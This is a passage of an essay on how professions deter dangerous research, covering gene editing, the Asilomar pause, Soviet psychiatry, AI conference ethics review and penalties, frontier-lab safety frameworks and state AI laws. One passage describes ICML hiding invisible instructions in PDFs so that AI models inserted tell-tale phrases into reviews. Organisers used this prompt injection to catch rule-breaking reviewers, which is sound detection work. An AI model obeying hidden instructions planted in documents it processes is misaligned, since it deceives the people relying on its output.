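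A newer Chinese case followed a similar sequence. A 6-year-old girl died in a gene-editing trial led by the neuroscientist Zilong Qiu, who left the death out of a paper in the journal *Nature*. The hospital paid a modest fine, but Qiu faced no public sanction. *Science* and Retraction Watch revealed the death in July 2026. Qiu was fired after a government investigation, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). In both cases journalists detected the misconduct and the state backed the penalty.

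Peers took less action against the Americans who had known about He's plans, and no court punished them. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut without publishing details of its review. In mid-2019, Rice University was still investigating Michael Deem, He's former doctoral adviser. Deem had attended a meeting where couples heard about the experiment and considered whether to join.

Peer disapproval may still have deterred others. Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who wrote a book about the scandal, told the Financial Times that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity" (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026). Only one is known to have done so by 2018, which could reflect a strong norm against it, but also a lack of money, interest or willing patients.

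### He's return on private money

After leaving prison, He Jiankui announced a new laboratory, but NPR's *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (2023) found him in a mostly empty shared office on the edge of Beijing. By 2024 he was working in Hainan, southern China, funded by private donations from Chinese and American companies that he would not name, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024). Some backers had offered to send him to countries with lax rules to continue his earlier work. He said he had refused and would much rather be back in academia.

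That preference suggests private money replaced only part of what he had lost. It may also have replaced less than his publicity implied. He told The Spectator that he had opened a Beijing laboratory with Chinese investors' money and was planning another in Texas. But another news report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of human genetic modification, says he admitted having no Beijing laboratory and that the Chinese government had confiscated his passport. A Wall Street Journal article, which the same group excerpts as *Chinese Scientist Ostracized Over Gene-Edited Babies Seeks Comeback* (2025), describes scientists' distrust as a huge obstacle to his new project, editing genes to prevent Alzheimer's disease in future generations.

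He has not publicly expressed regret for the aim. In March 2025 he posted that ethics was holding back science. He says he will not implant another edited embryo until it is legal and society accepts it. But China has since made implanting one a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, so his restraint may not be due to his peers.

### Investors and the next embryo editors

Investors have given more support to embryo editing than to He Jiankui himself. In 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) describes as the first to say publicly that it would try to produce gene-edited babies. A Californian startup, Bootstrap Bio, was also raising money for embryo editing, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Designer baby’ startup*. A third company, Preventive, has backing from the family office of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and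 from Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately said they had found an interested couple. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said no pregnancy would go to term until research had shown the method to be safe.

So a biologist who wants to edit embryos no longer needs a university's approval or a public grant. Being able to work without them raises r in the deterrence inequality for everyone in the field.

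The companies have still had to respond to the scandal. Tie promised to work "in the light, with transparency", and Harrington promised safety research first. Both promises answer complaints about He, who worked in secret and moved too fast. The founders seem to have changed how they approach embryo editing in response to scientists' condemnation, but not to have been persuaded to leave it alone. The remaining barrier in the United States is legal, since federal rules prohibit editing embryos that could become babies. NPR reports that some observers think the Trump administration may relax those rules.

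Restraint is also weakening in universities. In 2026 a Columbia University team led by Dieter Egli reported using a more precise method to edit human embryos that were not meant for pregnancy. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American academic laboratories (*Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*). Komor thinks the Columbia team may have broken it, and that if scientists accept the work, they will open the way to editing for enhancement. Egli disagrees that enhancement would follow, because the experiment found toxic effects that no one could justify without a medical need. It is debatable whether there was an agreement to break, since the team passed its ethics reviews and researchers in China had used the same method on embryos since 2017.

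American funders had little power over the experiment. For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions. NIH therefore has no grant to withdraw when someone goes too far. The Columbia team's funders included a Czech research institute, a New York foundation and a genetic testing company.

### Why biologists observed the 1974 pause

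An earlier generation of biologists had restrained itself more successfully. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked colleagues worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease.

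Researchers in the open scientific community appear to have complied, although they faced no formal penalty for refusing. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

The request was easy to obey. It named particular experiments, and the pause it asked for lasted about seven months. A laboratory that waited did not fall far behind, because its rivals were waiting too. Few laboratories had the necessary skills and materials, so a breach would probably have become known. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique and had the most to gain from continuing.

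The agreement lasted because of public funding. Berg's letter asked NIH to draw up guidelines, and in June 1976 NIH issued rules that bound the institutions it funded. A university that tolerated a breach then risked losing its grants. The rules did not bind companies, though most said they would follow them. During the pause itself, there was hardly any industry to object. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded to exploit the technique, dates from 1976.

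In January 2012, influenza researchers similarly chose to pause experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. Their field was also small and relied heavily on public grants.

Neither pause could stop people who secretly rejected it. Around the time of Berg's letter, the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

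Embryo editing lacks most of the conditions that helped in 1974. CRISPR is cheap, fertility clinics are common, American public agencies don't fund the work, and many who support restraint want it to last indefinitely. One advantage of frontier AI over embryo editing is that outsiders know which few companies are developing it. But those companies have their own money, and they could lose far more by waiting than seven months of academic credit.

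### Soviet psychiatrists leave before a vote

Peers can also exclude a whole organisation. From the 1960s Soviet psychiatrists helped the state lock up dissidents in mental hospitals, often with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included a zeal for social reform. The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), a federation of national societies, condemned the practice in 1977 by 90 votes to 88. British, American and other societies then pushed the WPA to suspend or expel the Soviet society at its 1983 congress. The Soviet society resigned early that year, before the congress could vote.

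The Soviet psychiatric society avoided a formal verdict by resigning, much as James Mitchell did at the American Psychological Association. Soviet psychiatrists kept their jobs because the state that employed them also wanted dissidents confined, and the abuse continued. Most of the dissidents left the hospitals only after Mikhail Gorbachev began to free political prisoners in the later 1980s.

The exclusion mattered more when the Soviet psychiatric society wanted to return. In 1983 the World Psychiatric Association (WPA) had said it would expect evidence of improvement before the society returned. At the WPA's congress in Athens in October 1989, the Soviet delegation publicly acknowledged that psychiatry had served non-medical, political purposes. The WPA readmitted the society on the understanding that victims would be rehabilitated and that WPA representatives could visit to check progress.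 If the abuse continued, the WPA could consider suspending the society again.

Six years outside an international federation probably did not end the abuse alone, since Gorbachev's government was changing much else. But that government wanted respectability abroad, and psychiatrists elsewhere could offer or refuse one form of it. The terms of return gave Soviet reformers an admission of the abuse, which their own leaders had resisted for years, and allowed outsiders to inspect.

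### The boycott of KAIST

AI researchers have tried excluding an organisation once, on a much smaller scale. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university, opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Local press reports linked the centre to autonomous weapons. On 4 April Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, published a letter in which more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries promised to boycott KAIST by refusing to visit it, host its staff or join its projects until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

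KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, saying that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would do no research that violated human dignity. Walsh and the other signatories called off the boycott within days.

The threat was credible because the signatories included some of the field's most famous researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a university that wants an international reputation needs people like them. KAIST could also comply easily, since Shin denied that it had ever planned such weapons and the promise therefore required it to give up nothing. The centre stayed open, the partnership with Hanwha continued, and KAIST did not announce that it had cancelled or altered any project. Its published plans included navigation for large unmanned submarines and software to recognise and track objects, both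 of which could be useful in weapons with or without human control. The signatories had no right to inspect the centre, so they could not check which kind the research would serve. Hanwha, which had far more to gain from the research, did not depend on academic visits and was not a target of the boycott.

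## What AI conferences, journals and preprint servers can refuse

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST first had to organise and collect signatures. AI conferences, journals and preprint servers already decide whose work to accept, so they could refuse dangerous research without taking that step.

Conferences matter more than journals or preprint servers in AI. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and treats conference publication as the field's central system for sharing knowledge. The most prestigious general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

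### From submission to decision

At NeurIPS, authors submit an anonymous paper with up to nine pages of main text and a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. Reviewers, many of whom have submitted their own papers, assess it. An area chair weighs the reviews, and the program chairs who run that year's conference make the final decision.

Reviewers and area chairs can also flag a paper that may break the conference's Code of Ethics. Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, who are volunteers with expertise in subjects such as privacy, law or discrimination. Authors can respond to the ethics reviewers' comments. Under the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds "in extreme cases", however good the science is.

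In a call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Rejections are rare, and in past cases the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The organisers don't reveal which papers reviewers flagged, so colleagues will seldom learn that the chairs refused a paper for ethical reasons. Its author therefore avoids most of the informal censure that Nagin thinks can hurt more than a formal penalty.

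### What the rules forbid

In 2020, NeurIPS started requiring every author to write a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. A year later it replaced the statement with the checklist. It adopted the Code of Ethics in April 2023. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) list safety and security among eight areas of risk, including privacy and environmental impact.

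Under most of the 2026 code, authors should consider risks, explain them or reduce them. For instance, researchers who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. The code has few outright bans on content. NeurIPS doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. A paper on how to make a general-purpose model much more capable would break neither rule.

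ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code but is more permissive. For papers on weapons, it asks only for a thoughtful discussion of the risks. It also doesn't require authors to fully address some risks, particularly those of "general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Many of the worst fears about frontier AI fit that description, since they concern what a general-purpose system might do later. Cases of plagiarism, fraud and collusion go straight to the program chairs, without ethics review.

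Many language-processing conferences share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Its editors can flag a paper for ethics review early on, and its reviewers can do so later. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* require a justification for each flag. One sample review in the service's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* concerns authors who used a false account to get into a website, copied users' posts and released them with the usernames still attached. That is a serious offence, but a small one compared with the dangers that worry critics of frontier AI.

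The preprint server arXiv moderates submissions but does not peer-review them. Its computer science section recently began taking review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, The Decoder reports. The rule is meant to curb a flood of papers, many written with AI. It would not apply to a paper presenting a new and dangerous method.

### How many papers ethics review has stopped

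NeurIPS has published more about its ethics reviews than the other venues, but the figures on rejections stop after 2021.

| NeurIPS main track | Papers submitted | Flagged for ethics review | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 419 (362 in a later count) | No figure |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | No figure |
| 2025 | 21,575 | No figure | No figure |

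In 2020 only papers with strong technical reviews went on to ethics review. According to the chairs, quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, they rejected four of the thirteen papers that reached this stage and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The blogger pointed out that outsiders could not tell what criteria the chairs had used, and worried about papers being rejected because people dislike their questions or results.

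The next year's chairs wrote that their goal for ethics review was "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection" (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, 2021). They conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which eventually got in. They rejected one because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions. Another paper was rejected from a separate track for datasets, partly for ethical reasons.

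In 2022 NeurIPS's ethics review chairs examined 31 dataset papers with confirmed problems and judged four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) doesn't report what the dataset track's chairs then decided. NeurIPS (2023) doesn't give the number of rejections either. ICLR and ICML publish even less, and their 2026 enforcement reports don't separately count papers refused over research ethics.

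Flags are a poor way of finding dangerous papers, so they can't show that such papers are rare. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. The chairs later found more problem papers by searching for keywords.

Even the specialists disagreed about which papers had ethical problems. In 2021, two ethics reviewers reading the same paper reached different conclusions in roughly a quarter of cases. In 2022, reviewers flagged over 112 main-track papers without giving a reason, and the ethics chairs found no apparent issue in 103 of them.

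The flags also mostly concern smaller harms than those at issue in frontier AI. In 2023, reviewers flagged 122 main-track papers over discrimination or bias, 91 over privacy and security, and 76 over inappropriate applications and impact. The form had no category for large-scale danger, so these figures don't show how often reviewers worried about it.

### What venues punished in 2025 and 2026

The same conferences have become much tougher on people who cheat or neglect their duties.

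| Venue | Offence | Papers rejected | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | A co-author's grossly negligent reviewing | 11 | 0.05% |
| ICLR 2026 | Procedural and content violations, including invented references | 779 | 4% |
| ICML 2026 | Reviewing with AI after agreeing not to | 497 | About 2% |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | Text largely written by AI | 178 | 18.4% |

ICML requires those who submit a paper to nominate someone to review other people's submissions, and some reviewers had agreed to work without AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who broke that agreement. They hid an instruction in every PDF, invisible to human readers, for AI models to include in the review two phrases chosen at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted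 its answer into the review form would usually submit both phrases.

The trap caught 506 reviewers, of whom 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration. ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, so co-authors who had done nothing wrong lost their papers too. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

ICLR used software to check references against databases, and at least three people then looked at each flagged paper. ICLR (2026) rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference. In a separate announcement, ICLR promised to reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it. During the review period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Threats, harassment and attempts at collusion followed. ICLR banned the community members responsible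 and rejected their papers, but did not say how many people it banned. The total of 779 rejections combines all "procedural/content violations", so a few might have involved harmful research.

arXiv now bans authors for a year if they submit AI output they haven't checked. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the rule in May 2026, according to The Next Web. A ban requires what arXiv's scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026), such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

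Venues have also made it harder for cheats to go elsewhere. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) allows the conference to share information with ICML and ICLR, suspend people permanently and report them to their employers. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML keeps a list of offenders that other conferences and journals can ask to see. This resembles the alert service through which one medical board learns of another's decisions. The NeurIPS code also allows such penalties for breaches of research ethics, but none of the conference's accounts of ethics review from 2020 to 2023 mentions suspending an author for dangerous work.

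### Why procedure comes first

Venues seem to punish breaches of their own procedures far more readily than dangerous content. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one of 9,122 main-track papers on ethical grounds. In 2026, ICML rejected about one in 50 papers over reviewers' use of AI. These rates alone are weak evidence, since careless reviewers may be more common than dangerous papers.

Comparing how the organisers responded once they had found a problem is more telling. The 2021 chairs allowed corrections to eight papers with serious ethical problems, and rejected one. ICML gave the reviewers it caught no such chance to correct what they had done. The year 2020 is a partial exception, because the chairs rejected four papers, nearly a third of those they sent to ethics review. But they had sent very few, and there is no sign that any of the four was dangerous on a large scale.

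One reason, as with medical boards, is that some charges are easier to prove than others. A venue can check whether a cited paper exists, but it can only forecast whether a method will help terrorists in five years.

Proof can't be the whole explanation, though, because venues act on imperfect evidence when they care enough. The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Its chairs used a commercial detector called Pangram, which scores a paper by the share of its passages that look AI-written. They explain in a post for NeurIPS (2026) that they decided to reject 77 papers on a high score alone, normally without appeal. Another 101 had lower scores plus other warning signs, such as an author who had declared no use of AI. A further 123 authors or teams had to produce evidence, such as earlier drafts, that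 people had done the substantive work. The chairs had tested the detector on different kinds of AI use with only ten text samples, although they cited audits that put its false positive rate below 0.1%.

These chairs argued that AI-written papers shift the work of checking onto reviewers. Cheating harms the conference itself, which can't run without honest reviewing. Organisers have a weaker and less immediate reason to act against dangerous research, because it mostly harms people outside the conference.

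ICML's reviewers had also accepted a specific rule in advance, so the organisers did not need to persuade anyone that breaking it was wrong. No comparable agreement exists on which AI research is too dangerous to publish. Luccioni and colleagues noted that laws and ethical standards differ between countries, and preferred norms that educate authors over penalties for "technically relevant and important research". This is a reasonable position for an international conference. But the argument for deterrence starts from a shared norm, and there is none for most of the papers that critics would want refused.

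### The dispute over sanctioned institutions

In March 2026 NeurIPS appeared to exclude a large group at once. NeurIPS wrote in its new handbook that it could not provide services such as peer review and publishing to institutions under US sanctions. According to The Transmitter, the handbook linked to a US Treasury website that covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* names the technology companies Huawei and SMIC among those affected. The recruitment site AcademicJobs reports in *CAST Halts NeurIPS 2026 Funding for Chinese Scholars Over US Sanctions Clash* that, on one reading, the rule barred 873 Chinese institutions.

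Within days, some senior Chinese researchers resigned from their roles, and the China Computer Federation urged its members to boycott NeurIPS unless the rule changed (Caixin Global, 2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced a boycott on 27 March. It accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as quoted in Tang's (2026) *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

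CAST could also withhold funding and recognition. According to AcademicJobs' *CAST's Bold Move*, it stopped taking applications to fund participation in NeurIPS 2026 and said it would not count papers from that year's conference as representative achievements in its own projects. It planned to redirect the money to other venues.

By 27 March NeurIPS had apologised and corrected the rule. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to go beyond its legal obligations. The corrected handbook links to a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies, and NeurIPS says its policy now matches those of other international conferences.

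The boycott probably hastened the correction, but it wasn't the only cause if the rule was a mistake, as NeurIPS says. An organisation that had meant to exclude these institutions might have kept the rule longer. Something similar happened in 2019, when IEEE, which publishes journals and runs conferences, barred employees of Huawei and 68 affiliates from reviewing papers. It lifted the restrictions about a week later, according to Synced's *NeurIPS Paper Reviews Released, Controversies Resurface*.

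Both episodes suggest that a venue can exclude individuals far more easily than a large, organised group. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers that year, and it gets them from the community that submits the papers. A reviewer whom ICML caught using AI had no federation to threaten a boycott on their behalf. A ban on everyone working at frontier labs would be more like the sanctions dispute. Technology company employees also help run the conferences. The two chairs of the 2026 NeurIPS ethics review, for example, work at Microsoft Research and Intel. Working there doesn't make them biased, but a conference that broke with the industry would have to replace many such volunteers.

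### What a refusal costs an author

Academic careers in AI depend on publications, so a long ban from the main conferences would be a serious threat. At leading Chinese universities, NeurIPS papers often count towards promotions and grants, and doctoral students rely on the visibility these papers bring.

Authors have much less to fear from a single refusal. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of main-track submissions in 2025, and ICLR accepted 27.4% in 2026, so both rejected most submissions. Authors expect to revise and try again, and NeurIPS has invited those it rejected on ethical grounds to do so. In the deterrence inequality, L is then a few months' delay. It would be large only if the chairs suspended the author or told other venues and the author's employer, as they can do with people who collude.

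Venues may have more influence by setting expectations. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford cited the NeurIPS process as one reason for setting up their own ethics reviews. If so, the conference affected projects its reviewers would never have seen, without punishing the organisations. The companies still control their own reviews and decide how strict to be.

Evidence that authors themselves have changed is weaker. The share of dataset papers flagged at NeurIPS fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The chairs took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the number of such papers had more than doubled and the reviewer guidelines had changed, so the drop could also reflect a change in the mix of papers or in how reviewers flagged them.

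### Can a venue stop work that is already finished?

By the time a conference reviewer sees a paper on a dangerous model, someone has already trained the model. Rejecting the paper also doesn't remove the code and trained models that, as Shevlane describes, researchers often upload to public websites, where anyone can download them.

This objection is decisive if the aim is to stop a particular project, but weaker if the aim is deterrence, because researchers who know that every good venue will refuse a kind of work have a reason not to start it. But they need to know the rule in advance. NeurIPS's ban on research meant to make weapons more lethal is clear enough for that, while an instruction to consider foreseeable harms leaves authors guessing what the chairs will think a year later.

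Refused papers can also appear elsewhere. NeurIPS lets authors post a preprint under their own names before or during review. Papers announced on arXiv become part of the permanent scholarly record, although moderators may withdraw those that break its policies. Companies can publish on their own websites. A conference rejection deprives academics of a publication they may need for their CVs, but anyone who wants to read the method can usually still find it.

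Reviewers may be unable to tell that research is dangerous. NeurIPS asks each ethics reviewer to take up to five papers and gives them two weeks for the main round. A paper reports only the experiments its authors chose to include, and the risk may depend on unpublished details, on who gets the model, or on what other people later build with it.

Conferences could require authors to submit the results of specified safety tests, so that reviewers wouldn't have to predict harm. Medical boards find narrow duties of this kind easy to enforce. The position paper chairs have already put the burden of proof on authors under suspicion by demanding their earlier drafts. But a rule on safety tests would cover only the models whose developers wanted a conference paper.

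Stricter rules could also lead researchers to hide risky work. An author who expects to be punished for describing a danger may leave it out, which is why the NeurIPS handbook tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. A company might stop submitting papers altogether, and outside researchers would lose the chance to find flaws in its methods or prepare defences. That would hurt security research, where publishing an attack often leads to a repair. It would matter less for projects that a company already keeps secret.

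## Who decides what is acceptable in frontier AI

A conference can refuse only the papers submitted to it, and frontier labs can publish elsewhere. The labs also write their own rules about which risks are acceptable. This matters because the first premise of the argument for deterrence is that members of a profession broadly agree that an act is wrong. If the most detailed rules on dangerous AI research come from the labs, a researcher who does what a lab asks will seldom break them.

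### Where frontier models come from

Companies account for more than 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Their share of frontier models, a narrower category, is probably even higher. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate of more than 100-fold every four years, which few universities could match.

The most capable systems are also the least transparent, because developers increasingly withhold their training code and the sizes of their datasets and models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's commentary on the Stanford survey. Meanwhile, the number of AI publications kept growing, so conferences have more papers to judge but less information about the models that worry critics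 most. An outside researcher who wants to condemn a particular training run may not be able to find out what the company trained, or how.

### How a safety framework sets a norm

A frontier lab's safety framework is its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's treatment of chemical and biological weapons shows how a company turns a vague worry into a working norm.

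Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company designs the tests, runs them before it releases a model, and decides what the results mean.

In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such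 tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

| Decision | A doctor's licence | Claude and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an offence or a danger | Legislature and medical board | Anthropic |
| Who looks for it | Patients, colleagues, hospitals | Anthropic |
| Who judges the evidence | Medical board | Anthropic |
| What happens next | Medical board, subject to the courts | Anthropic |

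The CB-2 threshold leaves enough room for judgement that two honest assessors could read the same results differently. Anthropic has to decide how rare an expert must be, and how much of that expert's work a model must do, before it has "replaced" them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 verdict, had to rely on public evidence. It highlighted how much the verdict depended on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, when Anthropic released an earlier model.

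Anthropic's safeguards also did not depend only on the verdict. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company added protections against new weapons to Mythos 5 although it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. The post recommends keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* acknowledges that criminals could misuse the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The company developed a separate line of models, Fable, for general release, and when it released Mythos 5.1, it let only vetted people and organisations use that model directly. This caution is welcome, but it was discretionary, and the company could relax it without crossing its own line.

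Crossing a risk threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company still planned to release Astra broadly, but would at first limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. An engineer who helped build Astra would have been following OpenAI's rules throughout, so a professional body that wanted to exclude that engineer would first need a stricter rule of its own. It would also have to persuade the profession that its rule should override OpenAI's.

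### What state laws add

Two states have turned safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow one. The company must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The legislature defined the harm it had in mind, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It left the company to decide which capabilities could lead to such an incident, how to test for them, and what result would be too dangerous.

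New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

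These laws make it riskier for a company to break a promise than to make a weak one. In California, a lab that commits to a precise test and then skips it has broken the law, and anyone who sees the records can prove it. A lab that promises only to "consider" a risk is unlikely to break the law. California also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification. Still, the laws give a professional body a written commitment it would otherwise lack, against which it can judge the people responsible.

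Illinois has gone further. Its law, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The federal government also checks some models. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the United States, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. So the labs don't always make the final decision. But the officials who overrule them keep their reasons secret, and a profession can't build a norm on decisions it doesn't know the reasons for.

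### Mathematicians against the labs

Mathematicians have spent much of 2026 trying to set terms for AI companies. Their dispute is about credit and understanding rather than danger, but it tests whether a profession with a clear view can constrain the companies.

The first attempt was slow and consultative, and grew out of a workshop in Leiden in September 2025 (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). The resulting *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) explains that its drafters wanted to preserve the discipline's autonomy and feared that company publicity was distorting the purpose of mathematics, which is mainly to expand human understanding. The declaration reserves authorship for humans, according to *What does authorship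 mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), and thousands of mathematicians have signed it.

The second attempt was a declaration that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published on 11 September after discussing it for only about a week. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that an AI system had just solved one of the field's biggest open problems. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They objected to companies treating famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, and a solution is only a proxy for that understanding. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that preceded the Leiden text.

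*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. That is far more agreement than surveys find among AI researchers about existential risk, but it wasn't unanimous. Fields medallist Tim Gowers publicly explained why he had not signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well", since mathematicians' idea of understanding has changed before. They already accept some proofs that run to thousands of pages and that no one person can fully absorb. One of the 2026 Fields medallists left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award, according to kubuondr's *AI in mathematics 2026* (2026).

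The labs continued to release mathematics produced with AI. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. On 2 December Google DeepMind posted two number theory papers that a team of AI agents produced under a mathematician's guidance. The labs also did not adopt the Leiden rule on authorship. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its papers as a company and that Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

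Two of the five premises clearly hold in this case. A norm exists and has thousands of signatures, and violations are easy to detect because anyone can read the name at the top of a paper. The mathematicians lack authority and a serious penalty. The International Mathematical Union's members are countries, so it has no company to expel. A journal could refuse a paper that names Claude as an author, but OpenAI didn't need a journal to make 722 manuscripts public.

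Computer-checked proofs weaken the journals further. Mathematicians have traditionally trusted a long proof because referees had read it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). For the rest, readers still depend on human scrutiny, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Mathematicians could in principle refuse to help check company proofs, but it is hard to boycott a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem their profession has worked on since 1859. The community behind Lean, the language the proof was written in, certified it within a day.

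This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a profession could restrain the labs through disapproval alone. The companies did not comply with the mathematicians, even though doing so would have meant giving up only some publicity and a line on the title page. But people outside mathematics had little reason to take the mathematicians' side. Governments might have backed them if the research had threatened the public.

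### Cryptography, where the danger is real

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. Cryptographers publish their designs, other cryptographers try to break them, and people come to trust the designs that survive. Publishing an attack is therefore normally a service to the field, as long as everyone who relies on the broken system has had time to replace it.

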